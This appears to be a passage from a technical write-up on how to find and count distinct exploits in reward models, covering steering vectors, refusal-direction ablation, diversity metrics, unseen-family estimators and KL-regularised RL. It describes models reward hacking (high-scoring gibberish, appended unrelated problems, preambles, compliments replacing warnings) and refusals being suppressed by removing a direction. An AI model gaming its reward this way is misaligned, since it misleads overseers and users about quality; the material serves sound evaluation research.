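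Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues (2017), in *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples*, had already proved the same limit for attacks on classifiers and used it to construct them. For each image of a handwritten digit, they built patterns at right angles to each other, all partly aligned with the gradient of the network's error. On average, 44 of these patterns per image fooled the network, and for the most vulnerable images over 200 did. Random mixtures of the patterns fooled it 99% of the time. Someone who measured the cosine similarity of the 44 patterns without knowing how they were made would probably count 44 unrelated solutions, although all were built from the same gradient.

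Averaging the steering vectors is a sharper test. If each of 20 vectors pushes 0.7 units along d, their average does too, while the parts that point elsewhere largely cancel. The average should therefore still produce code. When the researcher steered with the average, the model refused the prompt, as it does without steering. So the simplest version of the explanation, in which a fixed push along one direction is enough, is wrong.

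Averaging 20 vectors at right angles to each other also produces a shorter vector, with a length of about 4.5 instead of 20. Another commenter suggested scaling the average back up, and when the researcher did, the scaled vector produced code again. This result fits both a shared direction that needs a stronger push when the other components are missing and 800 separate coding directions whose effects add together, so it doesn't show which explanation is correct.

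### Where the vectors converge

A further reply pointed out that the layers between 8 and 16 are nonlinear, so vectors at right angles at layer 8 need not have effects at right angles at layer 16. The commenter tested this on a new, harmless question. Different coding vectors added at layer 8 produced activations at layer 16 that pointed in nearly the same direction. Random vectors gave much lower similarities. Vectors late in the sequence, which often failed to produce code, also produced activations less similar to those from the first vector.

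The search optimised the vectors to match each other at layer 16, so some of their agreement there comes from the search itself. The result on the new question is more informative because the search never used that question. Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, found more generally that directions at right angles can still influence each other as activations pass through a model.

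The number of distinct solutions therefore depends on where in the network one measures similarity. The vectors are completely different at layer 8 but have almost the same effect by layer 16. The same is true of a scorer. Its final output is one number, so the internal effects of any two texts that score +40 have to converge somewhere, however different the texts are. Texts whose effects converge early plausibly share a cause, because most of the network processes them alike, while texts whose effects stay different until the last layer may have reached the same score for different reasons.

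### When solutions differ only in parts that do nothing

Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, argue that a steering vector can never be uniquely identified from a model's behaviour. For small changes, a vector v changes the model's output by approximately Jv, where the matrix J gives each output's sensitivity to each activation. If Jn = 0 for some nonzero vector n, then J(v + n) = Jv, so v + n steers the model just as v does. The same is true for any multiple of n, so there are infinitely many solutions.

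These solutions all share one cause, because the part of the vector that affects the output is the same in each. The proof is about whether a solution is unique, and infinitely many solutions of this kind could still correspond to a single fault.

Their experiments test a narrower claim than the title suggests. In two models, they took vectors for five traits, such as formality and politeness, and added a random vector at right angles to each. Ratings of the resulting text changed by only about 0.12 to 0.13 standard deviations on average. But the original trait vector was still present in full, so this does not show that a vector at right angles could replace it.

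A second test, which used added vectors as long as v, suggests that these directions did have an effect. In the Qwen model, they moved the raw next-token scores by 85–105% as much as v did. Venkatesh and Kurapath emphasise that this was only about 0.7 times the difference between the effects of v and of an unrelated random vector, but a ratio of about 0.7 is what one would expect if every direction had the same influence, because two perpendicular vectors of equal length are √2 times as far apart as either is long. The ratios for the Llama model were lower, between 0.47 and 0.68, which is better evidence for their view.

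They also compared two ways of deriving a vector from the same examples. The cosine similarity between the two vectors ranged from −0.54 to +0.32, while the rated traits differed by at most about 0.25 standard deviations. The pair at −0.54 is hard to interpret. If one vector makes text more positive, one pointing largely the opposite way should make it less positive, so the similar ratings may mean that neither vector had much effect on sentiment.

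The solution is more stable when the method stays the same. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) computed steering vectors from growing subsets of 500 pairs of examples and compared them with the vector from all 500. For most datasets, the cosine similarity exceeded 0.9 with 100 pairs. The subsets came from the same 500 pairs, which makes high similarity more likely. A method can also return the same vector every time even though other vectors would work equally well.

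### Adding a direction and removing one

Solutions that have the same effect when a program adds them can have different effects when it removes them. Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) studied 11 categories of refusal in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction*, including refusals of harmful requests, incomplete requests and requests beyond the model's abilities. For each category, they computed a direction as the difference between the model's average activations on those prompts and on prompts it should answer. In Gemma-2-9B, the cosine similarity between two of these directions was typically 0.4–0.6, and several pairs were nearly perpendicular.

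Adding any of the 11 directions had much the same effect. The model refused more harmful requests and, at a similar rate, more harmless ones. The directions differed mainly in how they made it refuse, for example by citing a policy or by asking for missing information. They looked like 11 forms of one solution when judged by how often the model refused.

However, when Joad and colleagues removed the safety direction from the model's activations, refusals on safety grounds collapsed, while the model still refused about 30–50% of the time in four other categories, including incomplete requests and requests that treated the model as human. Those refusals must depend partly on something else. Removing a direction computed from a mixture of all 11 categories suppressed refusals much more broadly.

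Repairing a scorer is more like removing a direction than adding one. An engineer who corrects the fault behind one exploit wants to know which other high-scoring outputs will lose their scores. The refusal experiment suggests that two exploits can share part of their cause, so that repairing one weakens the other without eliminating it. It also suggests that a repair based on several kinds of exploit could correct the shared part.

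Balasubramanian and colleagues expect that training a classifier to tell specific pairs of classes apart would be an ineffective way to repair blind spots, and that the pairs are perhaps too numerous to cover. Extra training on telling geese from terriers might be enough if the region labelled "goose" extended only towards terriers, but it extends towards images of every other class they tried. They did not test this kind of repair, and the extensions might share a cause that a broader change to training could address. Adversarial training, for instance, left the blind spots further from their targets.

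Knowing that the region is connected doesn't help us choose between these possibilities. Removing the arm that reaches towards terriers would leave the others joined at the goose photograph. Similarly, correcting one direction in the twenty-direction scorer would leave nineteen faults in a set that is still connected.

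## How to test for and count distinct solutions

To find out how many faults a scorer has, an engineer has to run many searches against it, compare the outputs, and judge separately whether each output is good. Each of the studies described so far did only part of this.

### Running the searches

The engineer first freezes the scorer's weights and anything else that affects the score, such as a judge's instructions. Scoring the same few outputs at the start and end of the test would reveal an accidental change.

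Next, the engineer should set the threshold t at a low percentile of the scores of several good outputs, using a separate threshold for each prompt if the outputs are text. The engineer should do this before running any searches, so that nobody can choose t to suit the results.

The searches should differ in random seed, starting point and method. For example, two methods with five starting points each and four seeds per starting point give 40 runs. Comparing runs that differ in only one of these three choices shows how much that choice affects the result.

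Each run contributes only one output, such as its highest-scoring one, because several outputs from the same run may resemble each other only because they share ancestors, as with the fooling images that MAP-Elites evolved together. The engineer discards any output below the threshold but reports how many runs failed. High scores are easy to reach if 38 of 40 runs pass, whereas two passing runs leave only one pair of outputs to compare.

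People then judge the quality of the surviving outputs without seeing the scores, with some of the good reference outputs mixed in to check the judges. A second reward model is a poor substitute for people because exploits often carry over from one network to another, as many of the fooling images did. For tasks such as arithmetic, a program can do some of the judging by checking the answer.

### Four ways to compare two outputs

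The simplest way to compare outputs is by surface features, such as pixel values or shared phrases. Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Diversity-Incentivized Exploration for Versatile Reasoning*, use two such measures on groups of answers to a maths problem. The first measures how little an answer's word sequences overlap with those of the other answers. The second is the share of an answer's formulas that appear in no other answer, so an answer with five formulas, two of them unique, gets 0.4. If two answers used the same equations but shared hardly any phrases, the first measure would rate them as very different and the second would give both zero.

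An *embedding* is a list of numbers that a network produces to represent an output. Outputs with similar meaning or content get similar lists, so comparing embeddings can reveal that two differently worded essays make the same argument. The network should be independent of the scorer, because the scorer's internal representations of outputs with equal scores inevitably converge.

Embeddings are less reliable for gibberish. Embedding models learn from ordinary text, so the distance between two pieces of gibberish may mean little. Many of these models also read only the first few hundred tokens, but some of the gibberish scored highly only at its full length of 2,048 tokens. Embedding a long response in sections could get around this length limit.

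A third method is to subtract each starting image from its finished image and compare the resulting changes. For the linear scorer, the finished images have a cosine similarity of only about 0.03, but the changes all point along w and have a similarity of 1.

This also distinguishes the linear scorer from the twenty-direction scorer, which the measures of dimension, volume and connectedness could not do. In the twenty-direction scorer, gradient ascent follows whichever direction scores highest in the starting noise, so the changes from two runs are either parallel or at right angles. Forty runs would find about 17 of the 20 directions on average.

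Real networks are nonlinear, so the best direction can shift as the search proceeds, and two searches that exploit the same fault may make quite different changes. Different changes should not be assumed to have separate causes, since the steering vectors produced the same behaviour despite being at right angles to each other. In reinforcement learning, the starting point is a whole policy, so the engineer could instead compare how the average embedding of the responses to a prompt moved during training.

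The fourth comparison is the most direct test of whether two exploits belong to one family. The engineer corrects a copy of the scorer so that it gives low scores to the exploits from run A, then uses that copy to rescore the existing output of run B. If B's score also falls below the threshold, the two exploits probably share a cause.

A repair can be too narrow or too broad, so this test needs two controls. If the copy has only memorised A's outputs, new outputs that use the same exploit will still score highly. If it has learned to penalise anything unusual, it will give lower scores to unrelated exploits, and perhaps to good outputs too. The engineer should therefore check that the repair lowers the scores of fresh examples of A's exploit and does not change the scores of good outputs.

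The result may also depend on which exploit the engineer repairs first. Correcting a general preference for long answers might also remove an exploit that repeats the question, while correcting the repetition leaves other kinds of padding untouched. Repairing each exploit separately and testing whether the other still works would reveal this. The repaired copy is a new fixed scorer, so it is used only to measure the original.

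### What similarity to expect by chance

A similarity of 0.03 means little by itself, because two noise images can be almost as similar. The first baseline is therefore the similarity between pairs of unoptimised outputs, such as starting images, responses from the reference policy or, when the optimised outputs are gibberish, random tokens.

The second baseline is the similarity between pairs of good outputs for the same target. Suppose the average embedding similarity is 0.1 between random texts and 0.7 between good answers to one prompt. Exploits with an average similarity of 0.95 would form a tighter cluster than the good answers. At 0.4, they would be more alike than random texts but more varied than good answers. At 0.1, they would be no more alike than random texts by this measure.

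The good outputs should come from several sources. *Forty Shades of Blue* includes six answers from the language model Qwen3-8B to a request for a well-received book that often appears in lists of top books. In all six, the model named *To Kill a Mockingbird*. These are good answers, but almost any set of exploits would look varied compared with a baseline made from them.

For text, comparing responses to different prompts is also useful. Good answers to unrelated questions should be much less alike than good answers to the same question. If exploits are as similar across prompts as they are within one, the search has probably found a single pattern that works for any question.

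Forty outputs form 780 pairs, but each output appears in 39 of them, so the pairs provide much less evidence than 780 independent comparisons would. One unusual output can noticeably shift the average.

### The Vendi score

Friedman and Dieng (2022), in *The Vendi Score*, adapt a measure from ecology that turns similarities into an effective number of distinct items. Given n outputs, K is an n-by-n table of the similarity between every pair, with 1 for an output compared with itself. The eigenvalues λ₁, …, λₙ of K/n are never negative and add up to 1, provided that the similarity measure is a suitable one, such as cosine similarity. The score is the exponential of their entropy:

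VS = exp(−Σ λᵢ ln λᵢ).

Suppose four outputs form two identical pairs, and outputs from different pairs have zero similarity. The eigenvalues of K/4 are then ½, ½, 0 and 0. Their entropy is ln 2, so the score is 2. Four identical outputs would score 1, and four completely dissimilar ones 4.

When the groups are unequal in size, the score is lower than the number of groups. One of Friedman and Dieng's examples, a sample of 90 blue diamonds and 10 yellow squares, has a score of about 1.4. This is a fair description of what a typical search finds, but an engineer repairing the scorer still has two faults to fix.

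*Cousins Of The Vendi Score* (2023) extends the score to a family of measures that give different weight to rare items. For an order q other than 1, the measure is (Σλᵢ^q)^(1/(1−q)), and the original score is the limit as q approaches 1. For the diamonds and squares, order 0 gives 2 and order 2 gives about 1.2. The order 2 measure has the same formula as the participation ratio used in the measurements of high-scoring image sets.

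The order-0 score counts every eigenvalue above zero, however small. Real outputs are rarely exact copies of each other, so 40 of them would often score 40. Order 0 can therefore overcount faults, although it has the advantage of ignoring how common each one is.

All these scores depend on what the engineer chooses to compare. For 40 successful searches against the linear scorer, the Vendi score is about 39 if K contains the cosine similarities between the finished images, but 1 if K contains the similarities between the changes from the starting points. The correct count of exploit families is 1. Neither score measures image quality, and Friedman and Dieng advise using the Vendi score alongside a measure that does.

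Researchers more often report the average distance between pairs, which becomes less sensitive to additional groups as the number of groups grows. For equally sized groups that have nothing in common, the average dissimilarity is 0.5 for two groups, 0.9 for ten and 0.95 for twenty, while the Vendi score is 2, 10 and 20.

Su, Wegmann and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings*, tested 21 measures on three aspects of diversity: how many categories a collection contains, how evenly its items are spread across them, and how different the categories are from one another. They built sequences of five collections in which only one aspect changed, and checked whether each measure moved in the right direction. Average pairwise distance, the most common measure, did worse than several alternatives on all three aspects. Graph entropy, which first links the embeddings into a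 network, did best overall.

The number of exploit categories matters most to someone repairing the scorer, while evenness indicates which exploits an optimiser is likely to find first. The benchmark is only a rough guide to a test with 40 runs, because each of its collections contained 10,000 items. It also tested whether measures rank collections correctly, which a measure can do without giving the right number of categories.

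### Estimating the families that no run has found

Once the engineer has sorted the exploits into families, ecologists' methods for estimating unseen species can help estimate how many families remain unseen. Suppose 40 runs each end in an exploit, and the exploits belong to 12 families. Six families appear once, three appear twice, and the other three account for the remaining 28 runs.

The Good-Turing method estimates the chance that the next run finds a new family by dividing the number of families seen once by the number of runs, which gives 6/40, or 15%. The reasoning is that any of the 40 runs could have come last, and six of them would then have found a new family.

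The Chao1 estimate uses the families seen once and twice to put a lower limit on the total. If S is the number of families found, F₁ the number seen once and F₂ the number seen twice, it is

S + F₁²/(2F₂) = 12 + 36/6 = 18.

So there are probably at least six more families that these searches could reach. To derive the formula, let rᵢ be the average number of times family i would appear in 40 runs. If each family is fairly rare, the probabilities of seeing it zero, one and two times are about e^(−rᵢ), rᵢe^(−rᵢ) and rᵢ²e^(−rᵢ)/2. Summing each over all families gives the expected values of F₀, F₁ and F₂, where F₀ is the number of unseen families. For these expected values, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality implies that F₁² is at most 2F₀F₂, so F₀ is at least F₁²/(2F₂).

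The Chao1 estimate matches the true total on average when every family is equally easy to find. For example, forty runs against the twenty-direction scorer would find about 17 directions, and the Chao1 estimate would average about 20. If some families are much harder to find than others, the true total can be far above the estimate.

Small changes in the sorting can change the estimates a lot. If a repair test showed that two of the six families seen once were the same, there would be 11 families, with four seen once and four seen twice. The Good-Turing estimate would then be 10%, and the Chao1 estimate would be 13 instead of 18. The engineer should report how the estimates would change if any doubtful sorting decisions went the other way.

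In an experiment in *Post-training Large Language Models for Diverse High-Quality Responses*, researchers trained a language model to recommend a city to visit, using three different rewards, and drew 100 recommendations from each trained model. The effective number in the table is the Vendi score with any two different cities treated as completely dissimilar. No city appeared exactly twice, so Chao1 needs its adjusted form, S + F₁(F₁ − 1)/(2(F₂ + 1)).

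| What training rewarded | Cities named | Effective number | Good-Turing | Chao1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quality only | 2 | 1.1 | 0% | 2 |
| Quality and average distance | 4 | 3.0 | 0% | 4 |
| Quality and determinant | 11 | 4.6 | 7% | 32 |

The first model recommended Tokyo 97 times and New York three times. The Good-Turing and Chao1 estimates both suggest that there is nothing more to find. That is true of this model's recommendations, even though the world has many other cities. Both methods estimate what the same search would find if it continued, so they can't detect solutions that the search never reaches. A model trained with another seed might have recommended different cities.

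The engineer should calculate the estimates separately for each search method before pooling the runs. If gradient ascent appears to have found everything after 20 runs, but evolution then finds five new families, the first estimate covered only the families that gradient ascent tends to find.

### Restarts that begin in almost the same place

Changing the random seed may vary a search's starting points less than it seems to. Attacks on image classifiers often begin by adding random noise to a photograph and repeat the search with new noise if it fails. *Diversity Can Be Transferred* (Tashiro, Song and Ermon, 2020) measured how far apart these starting points are in the classifier's raw outputs. For a robust CIFAR-10 network, the average distance between pairs was 0.38, so the network responded to the different starting images in much the same way.

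Their method, output-diversified sampling, gives each class a random weight between −1 and 1. It then takes two gradient steps that raise the weighted sum of the class outputs, while keeping the image close to the photograph. New weights for each restart push the network's outputs in different directions. The average distance between starting points rose about 17-fold, to 6.41. Two steps of an ordinary attack gave only 0.43, so the extra steps alone do not explain the gain.

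With 20 restarts of 20 steps each (400 steps in total), the ordinary attack reduced the network's accuracy to 46.06%, and the attack with varied starting points reduced it to 44.45%. An earlier attack with ordinary restarts needed 180 restarts of 1,000 steps each (180,000 in total) to reduce accuracy to 44.51%.

Tashiro and colleagues measured the distance between starting points, so their results do not show that the finished adversarial images were more varied. Searches that start far apart can still end in the same exploit. But if 40 runs start from nearly identical places, they can be expected to agree. The engineer should compare the scorer's responses to the starting points before giving that agreement much weight.

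### Searches that seek variety

An engineer can also reward a search for finding outputs that differ from each other. This may uncover exploits that ordinary restarts miss, but the measure of variety then becomes a second proxy that the optimiser can exploit.

A set of responses can have a high average distance even if it contains only two distinct responses, each repeated many times, as long as those two are far apart. In the city experiment, when the researchers rewarded average distance, New Orleans and Asheville made up 85 of the 100 recommendations. The determinant of the similarity table avoids this problem because it is zero whenever any two responses are identical, however different the others are. For two responses with similarity s, the determinant is 1 − s².

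The determinant can still reward variety at the expense of quality. In tests on general instructions, the researchers weakened a term that limits the determinant's influence. The share of distinct four-word sequences in the responses rose from 0.69 to 0.96, while the average reward fell from 6.56 to 3.44.

The model that appended irrelevant text to correct maths answers produced false variety more directly. After solving a problem about gold and silver coins, it added an unrelated multiple-choice question about powers of five. After the researchers tied the reward to the prompt, it followed a problem about Bobby's lunch breaks with another about Bobby's dog. Embedding the whole response would make these additions count as variety, even if the solutions were the same.

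Hu and colleagues found a similar problem when they rewarded variety in maths answers. When they applied the reward to all answers, or only to wrong ones, the answers became much longer and accuracy fell. A length penalty stopped the answers from growing, but accuracy remained poor. Rewarding variety only among correct answers worked much better.

However, checking correctness would not have caught the appended text, because the answers before it were correct. Hu and colleagues also capped the reward for variety and reduced its weight during training, which may be why their model did not learn to append text. They measured variety differently too, so it isn't clear which of these choices made the difference.

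*Forty Shades of Blue* proposes a stricter condition, a *quality gate*, under which a response earns credit for variety only if a reward model scores it above a threshold for that prompt. The researchers first score five responses from the model before training. The threshold is

s_min + α(s_max − s_mean),

where s_min, s_max and s_mean are the lowest, highest and average of the five scores and α is a constant. If the scores range from 10 to 16 with an average of 14, and α is 0.5, the threshold is 11. A response above it earns credit according to its distance from the most similar of five other responses to the same prompt. Measuring to the nearest response means that one outlier cannot make a whole group look varied.

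Without the gate, a model trained for variety alone gave the most varied responses, but its accuracy collapsed when the researchers asked it for varied answers. Adding the quality and variety rewards together, also without the gate, worked only modestly when variety had a small weight, and larger weights reduced accuracy.

The gate did not remove every exploit. The researchers needed a separate penalty to stop the model from mixing languages. One model also learned to begin its answers with needless preambles, which the reward model did not penalize. Deleting the preambles raised the model's quality score on one benchmark from 2.739 to 3.302.

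The reward model behind this gate is a version of the Skywork model that scored gibberish above GPT-5's answers, so gibberish might well pass the gate if a search produced any. The KL penalty used in training makes a search less likely to produce it. Such a gate is still useful to someone looking for exploits, because it keeps the search inside the high-scoring set of the scorer under test, and people can judge afterwards which outputs are good.

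The final comparison should use a measure of variety that the search did not optimize. If the engineer suspects that part of each output is filler, they can delete it, then score and compare the outputs again to see whether the rest still passes and still differs. In the maths example, comparing only the text up to the final answer would have removed the appended problems from the count.

### Reading the result

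Dissimilar outputs are evidence of exploitation only if they are also bad. Given the prompt "Name a shade of blue" 100 times, the model trained with the quality gate named 40 different shades, all of which could be good answers. Similar outputs may all share one exploit, like the short stories that nearly all contained the word "galactic", so similarity is not evidence that the scorer is sound.

Most tests will produce both good and bad outputs, so the engineer should apply the table below to each group separately. If twenty varied essays were pooled with twenty near-copies of one piece of gibberish, the average similarity would be moderate, which describes neither group.

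| | Good outputs | Bad outputs |
|---|---|---|
| **Similar** | There may be one natural answer, or the searches may be too alike. Example: six recommendations of *To Kill a Mockingbird*. Next step: vary the starting points and methods. | One exploit dominates these searches, and others may lie behind it. Example: the "galactic" stories. Next step: penalise that exploit and search again. |
| **Dissimilar** | The task has many good answers, and these outputs are no sign of a fault. Example: 40 shades of blue. Next step: search harder for exploits. | There may be several exploit families, or one family with a varied surface. Example: patterns, static and scattered dots that AlexNet labels with confidence. Next step: test whether one repair removes them all. |

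## Which solutions training reaches

A fixed scorer may have thousands of unrelated exploits, yet a language model trained against it may end up writing only one. Training starts from a particular reference policy and usually includes a KL penalty for moving away from it, so some high-scoring outputs are much easier to reach than others. The best possible policy under this penalty has an exact formula, which shows how much higher an exploit must score than a good answer before training favours it.

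### The optimum under a KL penalty

Let r(y) be the score of a response y to some prompt, π_ref(y) the probability that the reference policy writes y, and π(y) the probability that the policy in training writes it. Training tries to maximise

E_π[r(y)] − β·KL(π‖π_ref),

where E_π is the average over responses from π, KL(π‖π_ref) is the average of ln(π(y)/π_ref(y)) over the same responses, and β sets the strength of the penalty. The best policy is

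π*(y) = π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z, or π*(y) ∝ π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β),

where the constant Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. To see why, take logarithms and rearrange to get r(y) = β ln(π*(y)/π_ref(y)) + β ln Z. Putting this into the objective makes π_ref cancel, which leaves

β ln Z − β·KL(π‖π*).

*A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) gives an identity in which only the KL term depends on π. That term is never negative and is zero only when π equals π*, so π* is the unique optimum.

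Dividing π* for a bad output b by π* for a good output g removes Z and gives the odds between them:

π*(b)/π*(g) = (π_ref(b)/π_ref(g)) · exp((r(b) − r(g))/β).

*GARDO* derives the same ratio for image generators. The ratio is easier to use in logarithms. Let Δr be the bad output b's score minus the good output g's score, and let c be ln π_ref(g) − ln π_ref(b), which is measured in nats. Each nat makes b about 2.7 times less likely relative to g under π_ref. The bad output ends up more likely than the good one when Δr/β is greater than c.

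Multiplying every score by ten has the same effect as dividing β by ten, so a value of β means little without the scale of the scores.

### Two invented exploits

Suppose a piece of gibberish is 2,048 tokens long and scores 26.3 points more than a good answer, which is the gap between the shuffle search's gibberish and GPT-5's answers on the Llama-based Skywork model. Suppose also that its penalty, before multiplying by β, is 10 nats per token higher than the good answer's. The extra penalty totals 20,480 nats, so the gain in score outweighs it only if β is below about 0.0013.

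Ten nats per token is reasonable for random text. If every token in GPT-2's vocabulary of 50,257 is equally likely to appear, the average negative log-probability per token is at least ln 50,257 = 10.8 nats under any reference policy. But the gibberish that Zhang and colleagues found was repetitive, and language models are good at predicting repetition. If only 200 of the tokens add 10 extra nats each to the KL divergence and the rest add none, the limit on β rises to about 0.013. *Don't Peek at the Answer* (2026) proves that the KL divergence of degraded reasoning grows at least in proportion to its length, but assumes that a constant fraction of the tokens depart from the reference policy, which might not be true of repetitive gibberish.

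A second, readable exploit might replace a necessary warning with a compliment. Its log-probability under the reference policy is 5 nats lower than the good answer's, so the policy writes it about once for every 148 good answers. The reward model scores it 2 points higher than the good answer, so a β below 0.4 is enough for training to favor it. The table compares the two exploits with the good answer.

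| β | Gibberish: gain in nats (cost 20,480) | Readable exploit: gain in nats (cost 5) | Most likely of the three |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 26 | 2 | Good answer |
| 0.1 | 263 | 20 | Readable exploit |
| 0.01 | 2,630 | 200 | Readable exploit |
| 0.001 | 26,300 | 2,000 | Gibberish |

Training favours the gibberish over the readable exploit only when β is below about 0.0012. Over most of the range of β in which training favours either exploit, it favours the readable one, despite its smaller gain, because it is much closer to what the model already writes.

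These figures describe the optimum, which training may never reach. A policy learns only from responses it generates, and at the start of training it would almost never generate this gibberish. Zhang and colleagues avoided this problem by using token swaps and removing the KL penalty.

### How the number of exploits matters

Suppose there are M_bad exploits with the same score and cost, and M_good equally likely good answers. Adding up the probabilities in each group multiplies the odds by M_bad/M_good, so the exploits as a group are more likely when

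ln(M_bad/M_good) + Δr/β > c.

At β = 1, one readable exploit has a gain of 2 nats and a penalty of 5, so one good answer is about 20 times as likely. But if there are 10,000 such exploits, their number adds ln 10,000 = 9.2 nats, which raises the total gain to 11.2, well above the penalty. The policy then writes one of the exploits about 500 times as often as the good answer, although the good answer is still about 20 times as likely as any single exploit.

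In this example, even before training, the reference policy wrote the exploits, taken together, about 67 times as often as the good answer. In general, ln(M_bad/M_good) − c is the log odds of an exploit over a good answer under the reference policy, and training adds Δr/β to it. An engineer can therefore estimate the effect of having many exploits by sampling the reference policy and counting them, provided they are common enough to appear in the sample. Prompts also rarely have only one good answer. If the good answer here could be worded in 10,000 equally likely ways, ln(M_bad/M_good) would be zero.

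Having many high-scoring variants also favors the gibberish. If each of its 2,048 tokens could be any of 100 alternatives without changing the score, that would add ln 100 = 4.6 nats per token. The net penalty would fall from 10 nats per token to 5.4, and the limit on β would rise from 0.0013 to about 0.0024, again compared with a single good answer.

M_bad counts outputs, not exploit families. Ten thousand rewordings of one compliment affect the odds as much as ten thousand exploits with unrelated causes. A scorer with one broad fault can therefore do more damage in training than a scorer with twenty narrow ones, even though the single fault should be easier to repair.

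### Why one run may show only one solution

*KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) uses the same odds to explain why trained models often give little variety. When β is small, a small difference in score becomes a huge difference in probability. Suppose two exploits are equally likely under the reference policy and score 43.8 and 43.7. At β = 0.1, the optimum makes the higher-scoring one 2.7 times as likely. At β = 0.001, the ratio is e¹⁰⁰. GX-Chen and colleagues say that a penalty this weak leaves effectively a single solution.

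If two solutions have exactly equal scores, the optimal policy keeps their relative odds from the reference policy at every value of β. A solution that is a thousand times less likely than another under the reference policy stays a thousand times less likely, even if the penalty is weakened.

*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) argues that a KL penalty prevents this kind of collapse, because the optimum gives nonzero probability to every output the reference policy could produce. This is correct, but an output that is e¹⁰⁰ times less likely than another will never appear in practice.

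*Beyond Mode Collapse* (2026) attributes the loss of variety to the direction in which training measures KL. Minimising KL(π‖π*) heavily penalises a policy π for producing outputs that the target π* makes unlikely, but penalises it less for omitting outputs that π* makes likely. A policy that cannot match π* exactly may therefore concentrate on one of the target's peaks. The reverse measure, KL(π*‖π), penalises omissions more. GX-Chen and colleagues argue instead that variety depends mainly on the strength of the KL penalty and on how differences in score compare with differences in reference probability. Both explanations can hold, because a policy can fail to match a varied target or can match a target that has no variety.

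Sometimes the scorer has only one peak, so there is only one solution to find. *When Do Gaussian Priors Fail?* (2026) works out a case in which the reference policy is a mixture of several bell curves and the score falls with the squared distance from one target point. The optimum is another mixture, with every curve's centre moved towards the target. If the curves have a variance of 1 and the score is minus the squared distance, the centres move halfway to the target at β = 2 and 99% of the way at β = 0.02, where the separate curves merge.

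### How an early lead grows

Without a KL penalty, any mixture of outputs that share the top score is optimal, so the objective does not determine which of them the policy will write. Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, show how training can favour one of them anyway. In their simplified model, the policy chooses among a fixed list of outcomes and gradient ascent adjusts one number for each. The logarithm of the odds between outcomes i and j then changes at the rate

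pᵢaᵢ − pⱼaⱼ,

where pᵢ is the current probability of outcome i, and its advantage aᵢ is its score minus the policy's average score.

For example, suppose outcomes A and B both score 1 and have probabilities of 0.4 and 0.2, and the remaining 0.4 goes to failures that score 0. The average score is 0.6, so A and B both have an advantage of 0.4. The rate is 0.4 × 0.4 − 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.08, so A's lead over B grows even though both score 1, because the policy produces A more often and so reinforces it more.

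When the outcomes are equally good, Sinha and colleagues go too far in calling the collapse onto a few of them inevitable and describing the odds as growing exponentially, because the outcomes' advantages shrink as failures become rare. If failures fell to 1% and A were still twice as likely as B, the odds of A over B would grow at a rate of only about 0.003, and with no failures left they would stop growing. A run of ordinary length could therefore end with A well ahead but B still present.

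On a two-dimensional grid with four equally rewarded regions, GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning that scores each response against others in its group, put most of its probability on one region, even with a bonus for variety. Dividing each outcome's reward by how often the policy produced it led the policy to cover all four regions. Its distance from a target distribution proportional to reward fell from 0.028 to 0.003. On a four-dimensional grid, the improvement was much smaller, from 0.00052 to 0.00037.

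The informal article *Mode collapse in RL may be fueled by the update equation* also attributes mode collapse to the update rule. It proposes a rule that gives each action only a finite amount of reinforcement, so that a policy can try the most rewarding action without collapsing onto it.

In *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy*, Huang, Xu and Li (2026) studied language models during training on reasoning problems with checkable answers. They define a *strategy* as a group of responses that training updates affect in similar ways, so reinforcing one makes the others more likely. On a set of maths problems, these groups largely matched different solution methods. In their experiments, the models gradually concentrated on one strategy as training continued, and accuracy eventually dropped sharply. The other strategies also became harder to bring out by prompting, so asking a trained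 model for alternatives may reveal little about what else would score highly.

A KL penalty did not prevent the collapse in those experiments. Huang and colleagues also prove that no fixed penalty can always prevent it, because one strategy will take almost all the probability if its lead in reward is large enough compared with β. The odds formula implies this too.

A strategy in this sense groups responses by how the policy learns them, while an exploit family groups them by why the scorer rewards them. Two exploits could rely on the same fault in the scorer but require unrelated writing habits. The policy might then learn one during a training run and never find the other, even though fixing that fault would remove both.

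### Diversity within a run and between runs

*GARDO* measures how variety changes in image generators. The researchers trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium against two automatic proxies, one that checks whether the text in an image is correct and one that checks features such as the number and position of objects. They measured diversity as the average distance between embeddings of images from the same group, so a higher figure means more variety. The quality column gives the score from HPSv3, a human preference model that they did not use as a training reward.

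| Proxy in training | β | Proxy score before → after | Quality | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | – | – | 9.70 | 21.84 |
| Correct text | 0 | 0.58 → 0.92 | 8.32 | 19.37 |
| Correct text | 0.01 | 0.58 → 0.86 | 9.89 | 21.32 |
| Correct objects | 0 | 0.63 → 0.94 | 6.91 | 15.91 |
| Correct objects | 0.01 | 0.63 → 0.81 | 10.17 | 21.73 |

These four runs used a version of GRPO that does not divide scores by the group's spread. With the usual division and no KL penalty, diversity fell further, to 18.15 for text and 15.6 for objects. Quality fell along with diversity, which suggests that the generators were doing more than dropping unsuitable images. The KL penalty preserved both diversity and quality, but the runs with it also made less progress on the proxy, so weaker optimisation may explain part of the difference.

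Adding a reward for variety raised diversity on the object task to 24.95, higher than the starting model's. The reward and the measurement both used distances between embeddings, so this figure is less impressive than it looks.

Runs can differ greatly from one another even when the outputs within each run are similar. Each figure in the table compares images from one trained model, so it doesn't measure differences between runs. Ten runs could each produce near-copies of a single exploit, with a different exploit in each run.

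With a KL penalty, the formulas above give an optimum that depends on the reference policy and the scorer but not on the random seed. If runs that start from the same reference policy end with different distributions, at least one of them fell short of the optimum. Without a penalty, the result depends more on which solution gets ahead early. If exploit A starts with a probability of 2% and an equally rewarding exploit B with 1.9%, luck in the first few batches could put either one ahead. If B starts at 0.001%, A will almost always win, so ten runs with different seeds will probably all end with A, even though B would have scored just as well.

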